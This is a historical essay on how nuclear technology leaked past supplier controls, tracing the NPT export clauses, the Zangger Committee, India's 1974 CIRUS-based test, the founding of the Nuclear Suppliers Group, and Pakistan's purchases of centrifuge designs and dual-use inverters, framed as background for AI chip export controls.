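# Nuclear technology leakage through suppliers outside nonproliferation controls, and its lessons for AI

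## What do nuclear supplier controls try to withhold?

Nuclear supplier controls are rules that states use to limit exports of the nuclear technology they make. The controls are meant to let other countries have reactors, fuel and medical isotopes without giving them the means to make a bomb. They grew out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, and they have leaked for most of their history. Leakage occurs when controlled goods or know-how reach a buyer the controls are meant to exclude. It usually happens through outside suppliers, which are states, firms or brokers that can supply the technology and that the controls do not bind, or do not bind in practice. Pakistan, Iran and Libya all bought centrifuge technology this way. Governments that now restrict exports of advanced AI chips face a broadly similar problem, though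 how similar is a separate question.

### Two routes to fissile material

A bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split readily enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Producing this material is the hardest step in building a weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). In practice, the material is either plutonium-239 or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235 (isotopes are versions of one element that differ slightly in weight). Even a state with good physicists and a finished design can't build a weapon without one of these materials, so supplier controls concentrate on the plants that make them.

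Plutonium forms in virtually every working reactor as uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons. The spent fuel contains small quantities of it, mixed with leftover uranium and highly radioactive waste. To extract the plutonium, operators reprocess the spent fuel by chopping it up, dissolving it in acid and separating the plutonium chemically. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that fuel that has spent only a short time in the reactor yields plutonium especially suitable for weapons.

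Most power reactors burn enriched uranium, but a reactor can run on natural uranium if it contains a suitable moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Graphite works, and so does heavy water, in which the hydrogen is a heavier form called deuterium. A country with uranium ore, heavy water, a reactor and a reprocessing plant can therefore obtain plutonium without enriching uranium, which is why nuclear export lists include heavy water.

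The uranium route starts with natural uranium, which contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight. A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins very fast with uranium hexafluoride gas inside it. The spin presses the heavier molecules towards the wall, and a circulating flow carries lighter gas to one end and heavier gas to the other. Two streams leave the machine, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer.

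One machine achieves little, so operators connect many of them in a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the quantity. Engineers measure each stage by its separation factor, which is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream divided by the same ratio in the waste stream. A factor of 1 means no separation. Wood and colleagues give 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges and no more than 1.004 for gaseous diffusion, the older method, so a diffusion plant needs far more stages than a centrifuge plant.

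That efficiency makes the centrifuge hard to control. A centrifuge plant draws about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a building used for food preparation, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. It also leaks so little gas that inspectors cannot detect the traces from more than a few kilometres away. A buyer can therefore hide one in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

A buyer may not need to hide it, either, because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant sized to fuel a single commercial reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. A country with one reactor can often buy fuel more cheaply abroad, but the saving is small. Even if enriching at home cost three times the market price, the final cost of nuclear power would rise by less than 10 per cent, which a government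 could defend as insurance against a cut-off. So an order for enrichment equipment is weak evidence of what the buyer intends.

Around 2007 SIPRI listed fourteen states that had or were building enrichment plants, and judged that enrichment or reprocessing facilities correlated extremely strongly with active efforts to develop weapons. That seems somewhat overstated, since Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are on the list. Such a plant gives its owner the option of building a weapon at fairly short notice, and this option is mainly what supplier states try to withhold.

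### What exporters owe under the treaty

The NPT rests on a bargain between two classes of state. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). If they join, they promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help anyone else make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection. In exchange, Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), preserves their "inalienable right" to civil nuclear energy and gives them a claim on the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information".

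The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Its safeguards are a system of accounting and inspection for checking that declared nuclear material has not gone to weapons. Wood and colleagues explain that safeguards deter misuse through timely detection. Inspectors try to notice misuse early enough for governments to step in, and if governments do nothing, the safeguards have no other way to stop it.

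The coverage of safeguards matters as much as their rigour. Before the NPT, a safeguards agreement applied only to specified material, facilities and equipment, so a state could open an imported reactor to inspectors and run a home-built one that nobody inspected. Since 1971 the standard agreement has covered all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*). Export-control officials call this full-scope safeguards.

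Under the treaty's export clause, Article III.2, each party undertakes not to provide two categories of goods to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. The first is nuclear material itself, which includes natural or depleted uranium, thorium, and the "special fissionable" materials (plutonium and enriched uranium). The second is equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material.

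The clause sets a condition on sales but does not ban them. An exporter could sell a complete reprocessing plant under it, as long as safeguards covered the plutonium the plant separated. The clause also does not plainly require a buyer outside the treaty to accept full-scope safeguards. Exporters in the early 1970s took it to require safeguards on the supplied item and the material that passed through it, but not on the buyer's other facilities.

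Article III.2 covers materials and equipment but not know-how. "Technological information" appears only in Article IV, among the things that parties undertake to share. The treaty does not explain the omission, so any account of it is partly guesswork. One plausible reason is that safeguards work by accounting for material, and inspectors cannot measure what an engineer knows, so a condition that depended on safeguards had to apply to something countable. Another is that limits on sharing knowledge would have weakened Article IV, which was much of what the non-weapon states got for signing.

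Article I partly closes this gap by barring the nuclear-weapon states from assisting others "in any way" to make nuclear weapons. But it binds only those states. West Germany and the Netherlands, Britain's partners in the centrifuge consortium Urenco, would take on no such duty by joining the treaty.

States have argued about the balance between Articles III and IV ever since. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, hold that suppliers must share civil technology without discrimination. The United States has replied that Article IV gives no unconditional right, and that a supplier may first judge whether a project fits the treaty's non-proliferation aims. France has argued that the right covers only non-sensitive items. Maletta and colleagues find the same dispute in three UN General Assembly resolutions, from 2021, 2022 and 2024, which passed with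 growing support. China submitted all three, although it now belongs to the main supplier group. The dispute probably weakens the controls in practice, because a government that thinks the rules are unfair has less reason to put money and effort into enforcing them.

### The Zangger Committee and its gaps

The treaty's drafters never defined "especially designed or prepared", so each exporting state had to decide for itself which pumps, vessels and tubes needed safeguards. A state that read the phrase strictly could expect to lose orders to one that read it loosely. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states from both sides of the Cold War met informally in Vienna to settle a common reading "on a basis of fair commercial competition" (Zangger Committee, 2026). The group became known as the Zangger Committee, after its first chairman, Professor Claude Zangger of Switzerland.

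The members reached agreement on two memoranda, which they published in August 1974. One defined the nuclear materials and the other listed the equipment. Together they became known as the trigger list, because the export of anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. For sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT, members set three conditions:

- The buyer would not divert the nuclear material to explosives.
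- IAEA safeguards would apply.
- The buyer would not re-export the item to another state outside the treaty unless that state accepted safeguards on it too.

None of this was legally binding. Each member declared that it would carry out the understandings through its own export law. The committee still works this way. It has 39 members and last amended its list in November 2025.

The first list was short. Its headings, as given in the United Nations Secretariat's *Other Activities Relevant to Article III* (1995), were reactors and their equipment, non-nuclear materials for reactors, reprocessing plants, fuel-fabrication plants, and equipment for separating uranium isotopes. Centrifuges came under the last heading, but the committee did not add a detailed clarification of centrifuge equipment until February 1984.

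Members could also be very literal about what the treaty allowed them to list. The 1974 list covered heavy water but not the plants that make it. When the committee moved to add such plants a few years later, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland entered a reservation because they thought the plants fell outside the legal scope of Article III.2 and that listing them would implicitly modify the treaty. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) records that the three agreed to control heavy-water plants anyway, but under a separate set of supplier guidelines.

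Two gaps mattered more than this one. France, a major exporter, had not joined the NPT and stayed out of the committee because it regarded export rules that depended on the treaty as discriminatory. Japan had not yet ratified the treaty. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history drawn from British archives, quotes an American official, Charles Van Doren, telling the British that the committee's explicit tie to the NPT had made its approach unacceptable to France. Van Doren added that, with hindsight, it might have been wiser to draft the conclusions without that tie. As long as a supplier as large as France could sell on its own terms, any member that insisted on safeguards risked losing the contract and having the plant built anyway.

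The second gap was know-how. The committee was interpreting Article III.2, so it listed only the material and equipment that the clause names, and left out centrifuge drawings even where it listed the centrifuge. Exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) after India's 1974 nuclear test, partly to deal with both gaps. France took part in it. In slides for the 2026 NPT review conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) still contrasts the Zangger list, which covers material and equipment, with its own lists, which also cover technology.

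The treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared" also leaves out machine tools and vacuum pumps with ordinary factory uses, however useful they may be in a centrifuge plant. Officials now call such goods dual-use items. They are harder to control than reactors, and not only because there are so many of them. Schmidt (2005), a former chairman of the Zangger Committee, points out in *Closing the Gaps* that governments give each other formal assurances about trigger-list items but not about dual-use goods, and that the IAEA would not normally be able to confirm where a particular dual-use item ended up.

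### Four kinds of outside supplier

These weaknesses have repeatedly allowed sales by four kinds of outside supplier: a capable state outside the agreement, a firm in a member state selling unlisted goods, a firm or port in a country with weak export law, and a former buyer that resells.

In the early 1970s France could supply nuclear technology but was outside the agreement, and China was in the same position for much longer. Such a state breaks no promise by selling. The other suppliers can try to persuade it, pay it or bring it into the group. If they try to bring it in, it can use what it has to sell to bargain over the rules before accepting them.

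A firm in a member state may be acting legally when it sells unlisted goods. Stewart found that the British government had information as early as 1976 about Pakistan's purchases of dual-use goods that no rule then controlled. Longer lists help, but member states have to agree on each addition, and a buyer can get around it by finding a substitute.

Weak export law is a different problem, because a better control list agreed in Vienna or London has no effect in a country that does not apply it. Schmidt argued that illicit networks either evade the rules or exploit states that have none, and that catching them is a job more for intelligence services than for the ordinary export-control system. He had helped to run that system, and the head of the IAEA was calling it inadequate at the time, so he had a reason to defend it. Still, he was right about states without rules. A workshop or free port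 in such a state could serve buyers whom no member government would knowingly supply.

A former buyer that resells is the hardest of the four for controls to reach. Pakistan is the main case. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who built up its centrifuge programme with designs and contacts from Europe, later offered parts and blueprints to others, and Wood and colleagues name Iran and Libya as customers. The Zangger Committee's re-export rule applied only to items that a member had supplied, so it did not cover copies sold by a buyer that had learned to make centrifuges itself.

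## How did India's 1974 test lead to the Nuclear Suppliers Group?

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay supplied by Canada, and the reactor's heavy water came from the United States, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). Canada and the United States, which both went on to help found the NSG, had provided these openly, on terms that did not clearly forbid what India did, so this was not leakage in the usual sense of evading controls.

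### A promise without inspectors

Canada proposed the CIRUS reactor in March 1955 as aid under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development scheme. The cabinet barely discussed it, as Rubinoff recounts in *Canada's Re-engagement with India* (2002). Ottawa wanted to show off Canadian engineering and act before the Soviet Union did, and it assumed that India, which also opposed nuclear weapons, would adopt similar policies. Stewart gives part of the reason the reactor came without safeguards as the fact that the IAEA did not exist until 1957. That can't be the whole reason, since a supplier could ask for its own inspection rights, as the United States did when it agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for two reactors at Tarapur.

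The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water for the CIRUS reactor, under a contract that American papers date to both 1956 and 1960. India promised to use it for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", but nobody had the right to check. *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (Sisco, 1972), sent to the State Department's deputy secretary, included a legal annex that described CIRUS as "subject to a peaceful use guarantee but not inspection safeguards". Because Tarapur and a newer Canadian reactor did have inspectors, the annex concluded that if India made an explosive with plutonium from an American-assisted reactor, the plutonium would probably come from CIRUS.

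Canadian experts who visited the CIRUS reactor in June 1968, almost six years before the test, told American diplomats that India had irradiated some of the fuel only lightly, which made it suitable for producing weapons-grade plutonium. They also said the reactor could yield up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022) summarises the declassified telegram containing their account. In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and write it off as scrap.

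### What counted as peaceful

The heavy-water contract did not define "peaceful purposes", and by 1970 Indian officials were talking openly about using nuclear explosions for mining and earth-moving. In a telegram that September, the State Department (1970) stated the American view that any nuclear explosive can be used as a weapon, so developing one for any purpose amounts to developing a weapon. American officials saw that India might read the contract differently. A second telegram, the State Department's *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (1970), warned of a "very awkward situation" if India used the plutonium first and argued about the wording afterwards.

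On 16 November 1970, American diplomats gave India's Atomic Energy Commission an aide-memoire, a note recording their government's position. The United States would not regard the use of plutonium from the CIRUS reactor in an explosive, whatever the intended purpose, as research into or use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes. India replied that it did not intend to build nuclear weapons but was free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. In 1972, the State Department's intelligence bureau correctly predicted that India would call an explosion peaceful and consistent with its agreements.

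The United States had little leverage to back up the note. According to the 1972 annex, the only useful penalty was to stop supplying enriched uranium to Tarapur, and then only if the United States could show that the plutonium came from a reactor it had assisted. India might have lost up to 400 megawatts of electricity in a cut-off. But it could have refused to pay the $15 million it owed for fuel and the $73 million it owed on the plant's loan, and France or the Soviet Union might have supplied the fuel instead.

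### India's case

Kewal Singh, India's foreign secretary, explained India's position to the American chargé d'affaires two hours after the explosion. Schneider reported in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* that Singh called the test an experiment to keep India abreast of peaceful uses, and said India stayed out of the NPT because the treaty discriminated against countries without nuclear weapons.

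A booklet that the Indian embassy circulated that year, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Kaul, T.N* folder, makes the argument at more length. It says that the 1963 test-ban treaty allowed underground tests and that this one had produced no fallout. It also objects to a double standard, saying that China was still testing in the atmosphere with little protest because détente was under way, while the big powers were promising reactors to other non-nuclear countries and trusting their assurances. The booklet also quotes the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974 to limit underground weapons tests, which left peaceful explosions for a separate treaty. This suggested that the two largest nuclear powers also recognised peaceful explosions as a distinct category. The United States answered, in the State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department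 of State to All Diplomatic Posts*, that the separate treaty was meant to stop supposedly peaceful explosions from being used to get round the limit.

India's position seems fairly strong on the wording of its contracts. Rubinoff, who does not defend the test, finds that India broke no agreement with Canada. The United States gave its interpretation at least ten years after the heavy-water sale, and India replied with a different one. Indian officials had not lied either. Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, reviewed their public statements on the day of the test and found "no dissimulation". The booklet's claim of "100 per cent Indian technology, materials, and personnel" is much harder to accept, because the reactor came from Canada and the heavy water from the United States. The United States was also right that a nuclear device that can move earth can destroy a city, and India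 tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Canada reacted most strongly. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had warned Indira Gandhi in writing about the consequences, and his government now suspended nuclear cooperation and most other aid. The United States was more restrained, partly because it shared the blame. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. In August the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) argued that Washington had to challenge India over CIRUS, because other would-be nuclear states were watching, but should first secure India's assurances about Tarapur.

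### An older worry about France

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* calls the NSG "a direct response to India's test". The test did prompt the decision to set up the group, but the idea came partly from earlier US planning. On 25 March 1974, eight weeks before the explosion, an interagency committee proposed talks with other suppliers on limits for enrichment and reprocessing technology. In its report, the National Security Council's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), the committee judged the Zangger Committee the wrong place for these talks because of its tie to the NPT.

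The officials who wrote it were worried more about France than about India. If the other exporters expected France to undercut them, they might stop following the trigger list, and at worst "the entire arrangement could collapse". They had some reason to worry. According to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, France had offered India reactors for Tarapur with no safeguards, and India chose the partly safeguarded American ones because they came with a cheap loan. After the 1974 test, France's atomic energy commission congratulated its Indian counterpart by telegram, while the French foreign ministry began renegotiating its contracts with India.

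The test drew more attention to the problem. The fullest account of what followed is the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), which draws on American records because France keeps its nuclear files closed. On 3 June Kissinger approved consultations on "common principles" for enrichment exports. In July a State Department paper identified French non-cooperation as the greatest potential obstacle to export controls. At a staff meeting on 2 August Kissinger decided to go ahead, though he was reluctant to have the United States "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote", when proliferation threatened fifty other countries first.

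Kissinger's advisers offered him either a large, well-publicised conference or a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states. He chose the smaller meeting, probably because a small group of governments could agree more easily. This also meant that the countries buying nuclear technology would have no say in the rules.

### Five points, and seven governments

The American proposal had five points, which Stewart reproduces from the diplomatic note that went out with the invitations:

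- Suppliers would cooperate with non-nuclear-weapon states only under agreements on peaceful use. In the State Department's version this ruled out "peaceful" nuclear explosives.
- They would supply nuclear items only under IAEA safeguards, which would also cover the material those items produced.
- They would show special restraint over weapons-grade material and over enrichment and reprocessing equipment or technology.
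- They would require buyers to protect materials and plants physically.
- They might set stringent conditions for countries or regions where such exports could add to the risk of conflict.

The first two points dealt with CIRUS directly, by settling what "peaceful" meant and by putting inspectors in.

The United States approached the Soviet Union in October 1974. The Soviet Union was not yet a large exporter, but it had co-sponsored the NPT and was cautious with its own customers. American officials worried mainly that it might dislike being the only communist state at the first meeting, so they were ready to describe that meeting as the "nucleus" of a larger group that could include Soviet allies. By late December the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had accepted. West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, which made France's attendance necessary. Japan had not replied.

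France took longer. President Giscard d'Estaing told President Ford in December that France would not join the NPT but would follow its rules, and the two agreed on the need for uniform rules without a central licensing body (*Memorandum of Conversation*, 2023). French officials were more guarded. They had no trouble with the first two points, but they opposed safeguards on a buyer's whole fuel cycle and were wary of the fifth point, according to a British file note (*Page 16 from FCO 66751*, 2023). They feared being outvoted at a conference or appearing to belong to a club of nuclear "haves". American officials thought France had its own reasons to cooperate, because it wanted to stay the only nuclear-weapon state in continental Western Europe, was investing heavily in enrichment and did not want competitors, and depended on highly enriched uranium from the United States.

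A pending West German sale of nuclear technology to Brazil, under safeguards that Washington considered loose, made the matter more urgent. West Germany would not join talks about the sale unless France did too.

Kissinger settled the terms of the suppliers' meetings in a letter to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, which the ambassador received on 18 April 1975. The State Department's *Exploratory Meeting of Nuclear Suppliers* (1975) contains the text. Kissinger promised that the suppliers would decide by "common agreement", without pressure on any one of them, and that the meetings would be confidential and informal. No institution would enforce the results. Suppliers could receive exceptions or even be released from their commitments. Decisions would not apply to existing contracts "as a general rule", although he left open the possibility of discussing special cases. Later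 that month, the seven governments (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) met in London.

### The 1975 guidelines

By November they had a text. It was not a treaty but a set of "common policies" for each government to carry out under its own law. For exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, a supplier was to:

- obtain the buyer government's assurance that it would not use the goods for any nuclear explosion;
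- supply trigger-list items only under IAEA safeguards, and require physical protection;
- use restraint in transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology;
- require its own consent before an enrichment plant it had supplied went above 20 per cent uranium-235;
- obtain assurances about re-export, including of items derived from the plant it had supplied;
- consult the other suppliers over sensitive cases.

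The two-page trigger list built on the Zangger Committee's list but added technology, including the know-how for running a centrifuge plant. On paper, the guidelines therefore filled the gap that Article III.2 had left. If they had been in force in the 1950s and India had accepted them, the CIRUS reactor would have come with an explicit ban on its use for nuclear explosives and with inspectors to monitor the plutonium. To carry out the 1974 test, India would then have had to openly violate those terms or get a reactor from somewhere else.

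George Vest, the American official who ran the negotiations, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself. The United States had wanted suppliers to take part in running any enrichment or reprocessing plant they sold, but the others resisted and the group made this optional. The guidelines also did not define "restraint", and their list of controlled items left out dual-use items. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* records that in March 1976 Sauvagnargues replied to a letter from Kissinger about a French reprocessing plant for Pakistan by arguing that the sale fitted the London principles. His argument had some basis, since the guidelines did not prohibit such sales and France had tightened the safeguards on this one.

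### The dispute over full-scope safeguards

The negotiators saw the largest gap in the guidelines but could not close it. The guidelines required only "project safeguards", which covered the exported item and what it produced, rather than full-scope safeguards, which would have covered all of the buyer's nuclear facilities. In 1974 India had inspectors at Tarapur but none at CIRUS, which a project rule allowed. Under a full-scope rule, the United States could not have fuelled Tarapur unless India opened CIRUS to inspectors as well. Such a rule would have given suppliers some leverage over plants they had not sold, including those the buyer had built itself.

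Canada pressed for it at the London meeting in September 1975. According to Stewart, the British counted four of the seven governments in favour and two more that would agree if France did. France refused, calling the demand "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on states that had chosen not to sign. France had not signed the treaty either, and it did not want to side with other suppliers against its customers.

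France offered an alternative that officials called the contamination principle. In the version Britain had explored that summer, any facility that handled safeguarded material would also come under safeguards. France argued that this approach would achieve nearly the same thing in practice. That seems optimistic, because a buyer who kept imported and domestic material strictly apart could still run an uninspected plant, and a government that wanted a bomb would have a strong reason to do so.

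Kissinger might have backed Canada, since the original American paper had included comprehensive safeguards, but he stayed out of the dispute to avoid losing France. When they met in October, Trudeau complained to him about "crass business interests" that treated proliferation as insoluble and therefore went ahead with sales. A British compromise in November satisfied nobody, and France agreed only to consider the question again later.

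The outcome followed from the promise to decide by consensus. Every member could block a rule, so the group could adopt only rules that its least willing member would accept. On this question, that member was France. French officials had predicted during the talks that the result would be the least common denominator, and Vest had replied that this was "the nature of such activities". He seems to have had little choice, because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France. A stricter group would probably have had four members, leaving three important exporters free to take the business that the four turned down.

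France shares the blame for this failure with other members. President Carter took office in 1977 and reversed Kissinger's position by pressing for full-scope safeguards, but by then West Germany, like France, opposed them. France talked of leaving, or of ending the meetings on the grounds that the group had "fully achieved" its aims, and Washington persuaded it not to withdraw. Stewart blames France's refusal for the group's unfinished state, but he also shows that France and other members deliberately let the meetings lapse when they could have kept working on other known problems, such as dual-use goods. The group did not make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply until 1992, and in 2008 it exempted India from them.

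### Was the group a cartel?

Developing countries objected to the NSG almost as soon as they heard of it, because a few rich or powerful states were meeting in secret to decide what everyone else could buy. Word of the meetings got out fairly early. According to the British file *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023), by late October 1975 officials were discussing a *Financial Times* article on the state of the talks and worrying that it would scare off the French.

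The accusation was weak as a charge of price-fixing, because the guidelines set no prices or quotas and the group did not share out customers. But the suppliers did want to stop buyers from playing them off against each other, partly for commercial reasons. The March 1974 report to the White House said that common terms could prevent "potentially substantial losses" of American sales. France said it aimed to harmonise the rules so that no supplier would gain a commercial advantage from laxity. Whatever its purpose, such an arrangement would hurt buyers who had hoped to get a better deal by shopping around.

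The charge of discrimination was stronger. The guidelines applied only to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, and Britain's stated objectives in 1975 included protecting its status as a nuclear-weapon state and sparing its nuclear industry unnecessary burdens. In November 1975 the members discussed bringing in developing "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but decided nothing. The group expanded in 1976, mostly to other industrial states in Western Europe and the Soviet bloc. The members considered inviting Australia, a uranium supplier, but left it out because they would then have had to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon.

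The suppliers answered the charge in two ways. At France's insistence, the guidelines treated buyers inside and outside the NPT alike, so that nobody could call the guidelines a punishment for refusing to sign the treaty. In September 1977 the members also agreed to send the guidelines to the IAEA for publication, partly so that exporting firms would know the rules and partly to dispel talk of a "secret cartel". The State Department had hesitated because publication would show that the guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards. The IAEA issued the text in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254, with letters from fifteen governments. The group did not meet again until 1991.

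## How did Pakistan buy a centrifuge programme despite the suppliers' rules?

The IAEA published the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines in February 1978. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) dates Pakistan's first uranium enrichment to 4 April that year. The guidelines covered centrifuge plants and the know-how to run them, but Pakistan did not order a plant or license a design. A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands, and Pakistani agents then ordered the parts separately, many of them from firms in Western Europe. The agents mostly chose goods that no control list mentioned.

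### Khan in the Netherlands

Khan moved to Europe in 1961 and took a doctorate in metallurgical engineering at Leuven in Belgium. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch laboratory that did contract work for the Dutch partner in Urenco. Within a week he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo. He had no clearance for the site, but his employers allowed the visit, and he went back many times.

In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, Abdul Qadeer Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services. Later that year the Almelo plant gave him German documents on two advanced centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, to translate into Dutch, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. Dutch intelligence had watched him since soon after he joined FDO because he kept asking about matters outside his own projects, but he stayed on enrichment work until October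 1975. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

The supplier contacts may have been as useful as the blueprints. A centrifuge has around 100 parts, and an engineer cannot tell from a drawing which firm can make a part to the required standard.

Accounts differ on which designs Khan took. Laufer traces Pakistan's first model, the P-1, to the German G-1. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, cites experts who think parts of the P-1 resemble the 4-M, a later Dutch machine. A secret Dutch government report noted in July 1979 that Khan had access to 4-M technology. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years for espionage in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons, and prosecutors did not try again.

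### Parts on no list

Pakistan began buying before Khan left. In August 1975 S. A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, asked a Dutch company for inverters, which supply electric motors with current at a chosen frequency. In 1976 another Dutch firm, Van Doorne Transmissie, supplied about 6,200 hard steel tubes suitable for centrifuge casings, without an export licence. That figure comes from a student newspaper story that American diplomats relayed in a cable, now held by the National Security Archive. A Dutch court acquitted the company in 1984, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch site on nuclear history. By January 1977 a British employee at Almelo was reporting that Pakistan had asked for ten kilograms of uranium hexafluoride and that a Swiss firm was selling it large numbers of valves that could withstand the gas.

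Most of these orders were for dual-use items, which the trigger list did not cover. A British official quoted by Stewart said in January 1979 that if the government treated every such export as sensitive, it would "seriously penalize British exports", but that if it accepted any reasonable explanation from the buyer, it risked the goods going to a more sensitive use.

### The inverter orders

The best-documented case concerns inverters from Emerson, an American-owned manufacturer with a factory in Swindon. A centrifuge motor needs alternating current at a far higher frequency than the mains supplies, and an inverter provides it. Inverters also run lifts and many kinds of industrial machinery.

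Britain received its first warning of the purchases in October 1975, though Stewart and other historians date its knowledge of them to 1976. *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023) summarises a British letter recording that Dutch officials, on the margins of a Urenco security meeting, mentioned a Pakistani approach to Emerson about inverters. Nobody there proposed acting on it. The inverter model was unclassified, so the enquiry did not suggest a security breach in the Netherlands. Inverters also had many other uses, and officials did not yet regard Pakistan as a "sensitive" country.

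The matter came up again in December 1976, this time as an actual order. *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (Craig, 2014) uses British files to reconstruct what followed. TEAM Industries, a West German consultancy, wanted £400,000 worth of inverters for a government ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Emerson's managing director suspected they were for centrifuges and raised it himself with British Nuclear Fuels, the state company that ran Britain's own centrifuges. Its experts agreed that the inverters could have no other use.

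Officials were less sure. One at the Ministry of Defence thought the affair might be "wholly innocent". Michael James at the Department of Energy took it seriously but worried about looking silly if the inverters turned out to be for a paper mill. He also wondered why he had heard nothing from British intelligence.

The British government had no power to stop the sale, because exporters needed a licence only for goods named in the Export of Goods (Control) Order, and the order did not name inverters. It therefore asked West Germany whether German rules could stop TEAM. The Germans replied nine months later, in September 1977. They said they believed the inverters were for an enrichment plant, but that German law did not apply because a British company was making and exporting them.

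By then the first batch was ready to leave. The Foreign Office's lawyers were not sure whether the trigger list covered inverters, and Emerson could claim compensation if the government blocked the export on weak grounds. The shipment went ahead. In October the Ministry of Defence estimated that each inverter could run 1,000 centrifuges, and that the full order could help produce enough uranium for ten or more weapons a year. It advised stopping the export "if at all possible".

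Emerson reported a second enquiry, worth £2 million, in March 1978. The inverters were supposedly for a textile mill, but a British diplomat in Islamabad who knew the mill doubted the story because the mill could not spin cloth. Britain now had time to change its rules before the goods were made. It sent a paper asking for American views, which Locke passed to Joseph Nye, who ran non-proliferation policy at the State Department (Locke 1978, *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*). Locke thought inverters might fall within "the spirit if not the letter" of the trigger list. Nye questioned the quality of the British intelligence. The US government was concentrating on the reprocessing plant that France had agreed to build in Pakistan, and its agencies had seen no sign of an enrichment programme.

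Some British officials doubted that a ban would achieve much. According to a letter summarised in *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), several countries made inverters, so a refusal might only delay Pakistan while British firms lost their contracts. *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), a technical note, reported that Pakistan already had similar inverters from the earlier order, as well as trained engineers and enough design information for an ordinary electronics firm to make more.

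These were good objections, but ministers decided that even a delay was worth the cost to exporters. Licensing began on 9 November 1978. It applied to inverters with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz, according to *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Defining the goods by frequency avoided arguments about whether a manufacturer had designed them for centrifuges. Frank Allaun, a Labour MP who had been asking about the sale for a year, said that a third of the order had already reached Pakistan.

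### Approaching governments one by one

If Pakistan could place the same order in another country, a British ban would do little good and would hand Emerson's business to a competitor. *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023), a note on whom to approach, gives protecting the British manufacturer as a second reason for seeking parallel controls. According to Stewart, Britain had two priority lists, one of countries known to make inverters (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland) and one of countries that probably could (Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy).

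On 26 October 1978, Britain began approaching supplier governments about Pakistan's orders. It argued that these "piecemeal" orders made sense only as parts of a plant for weapons-grade uranium, according to the State Department's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1978).

The NSG was no longer meeting, and Britain had two other reasons for not using it. British officials feared that the Soviet Union, which was a member, might exploit the affair to draw Pakistan away from the West, and France preferred informal contacts.

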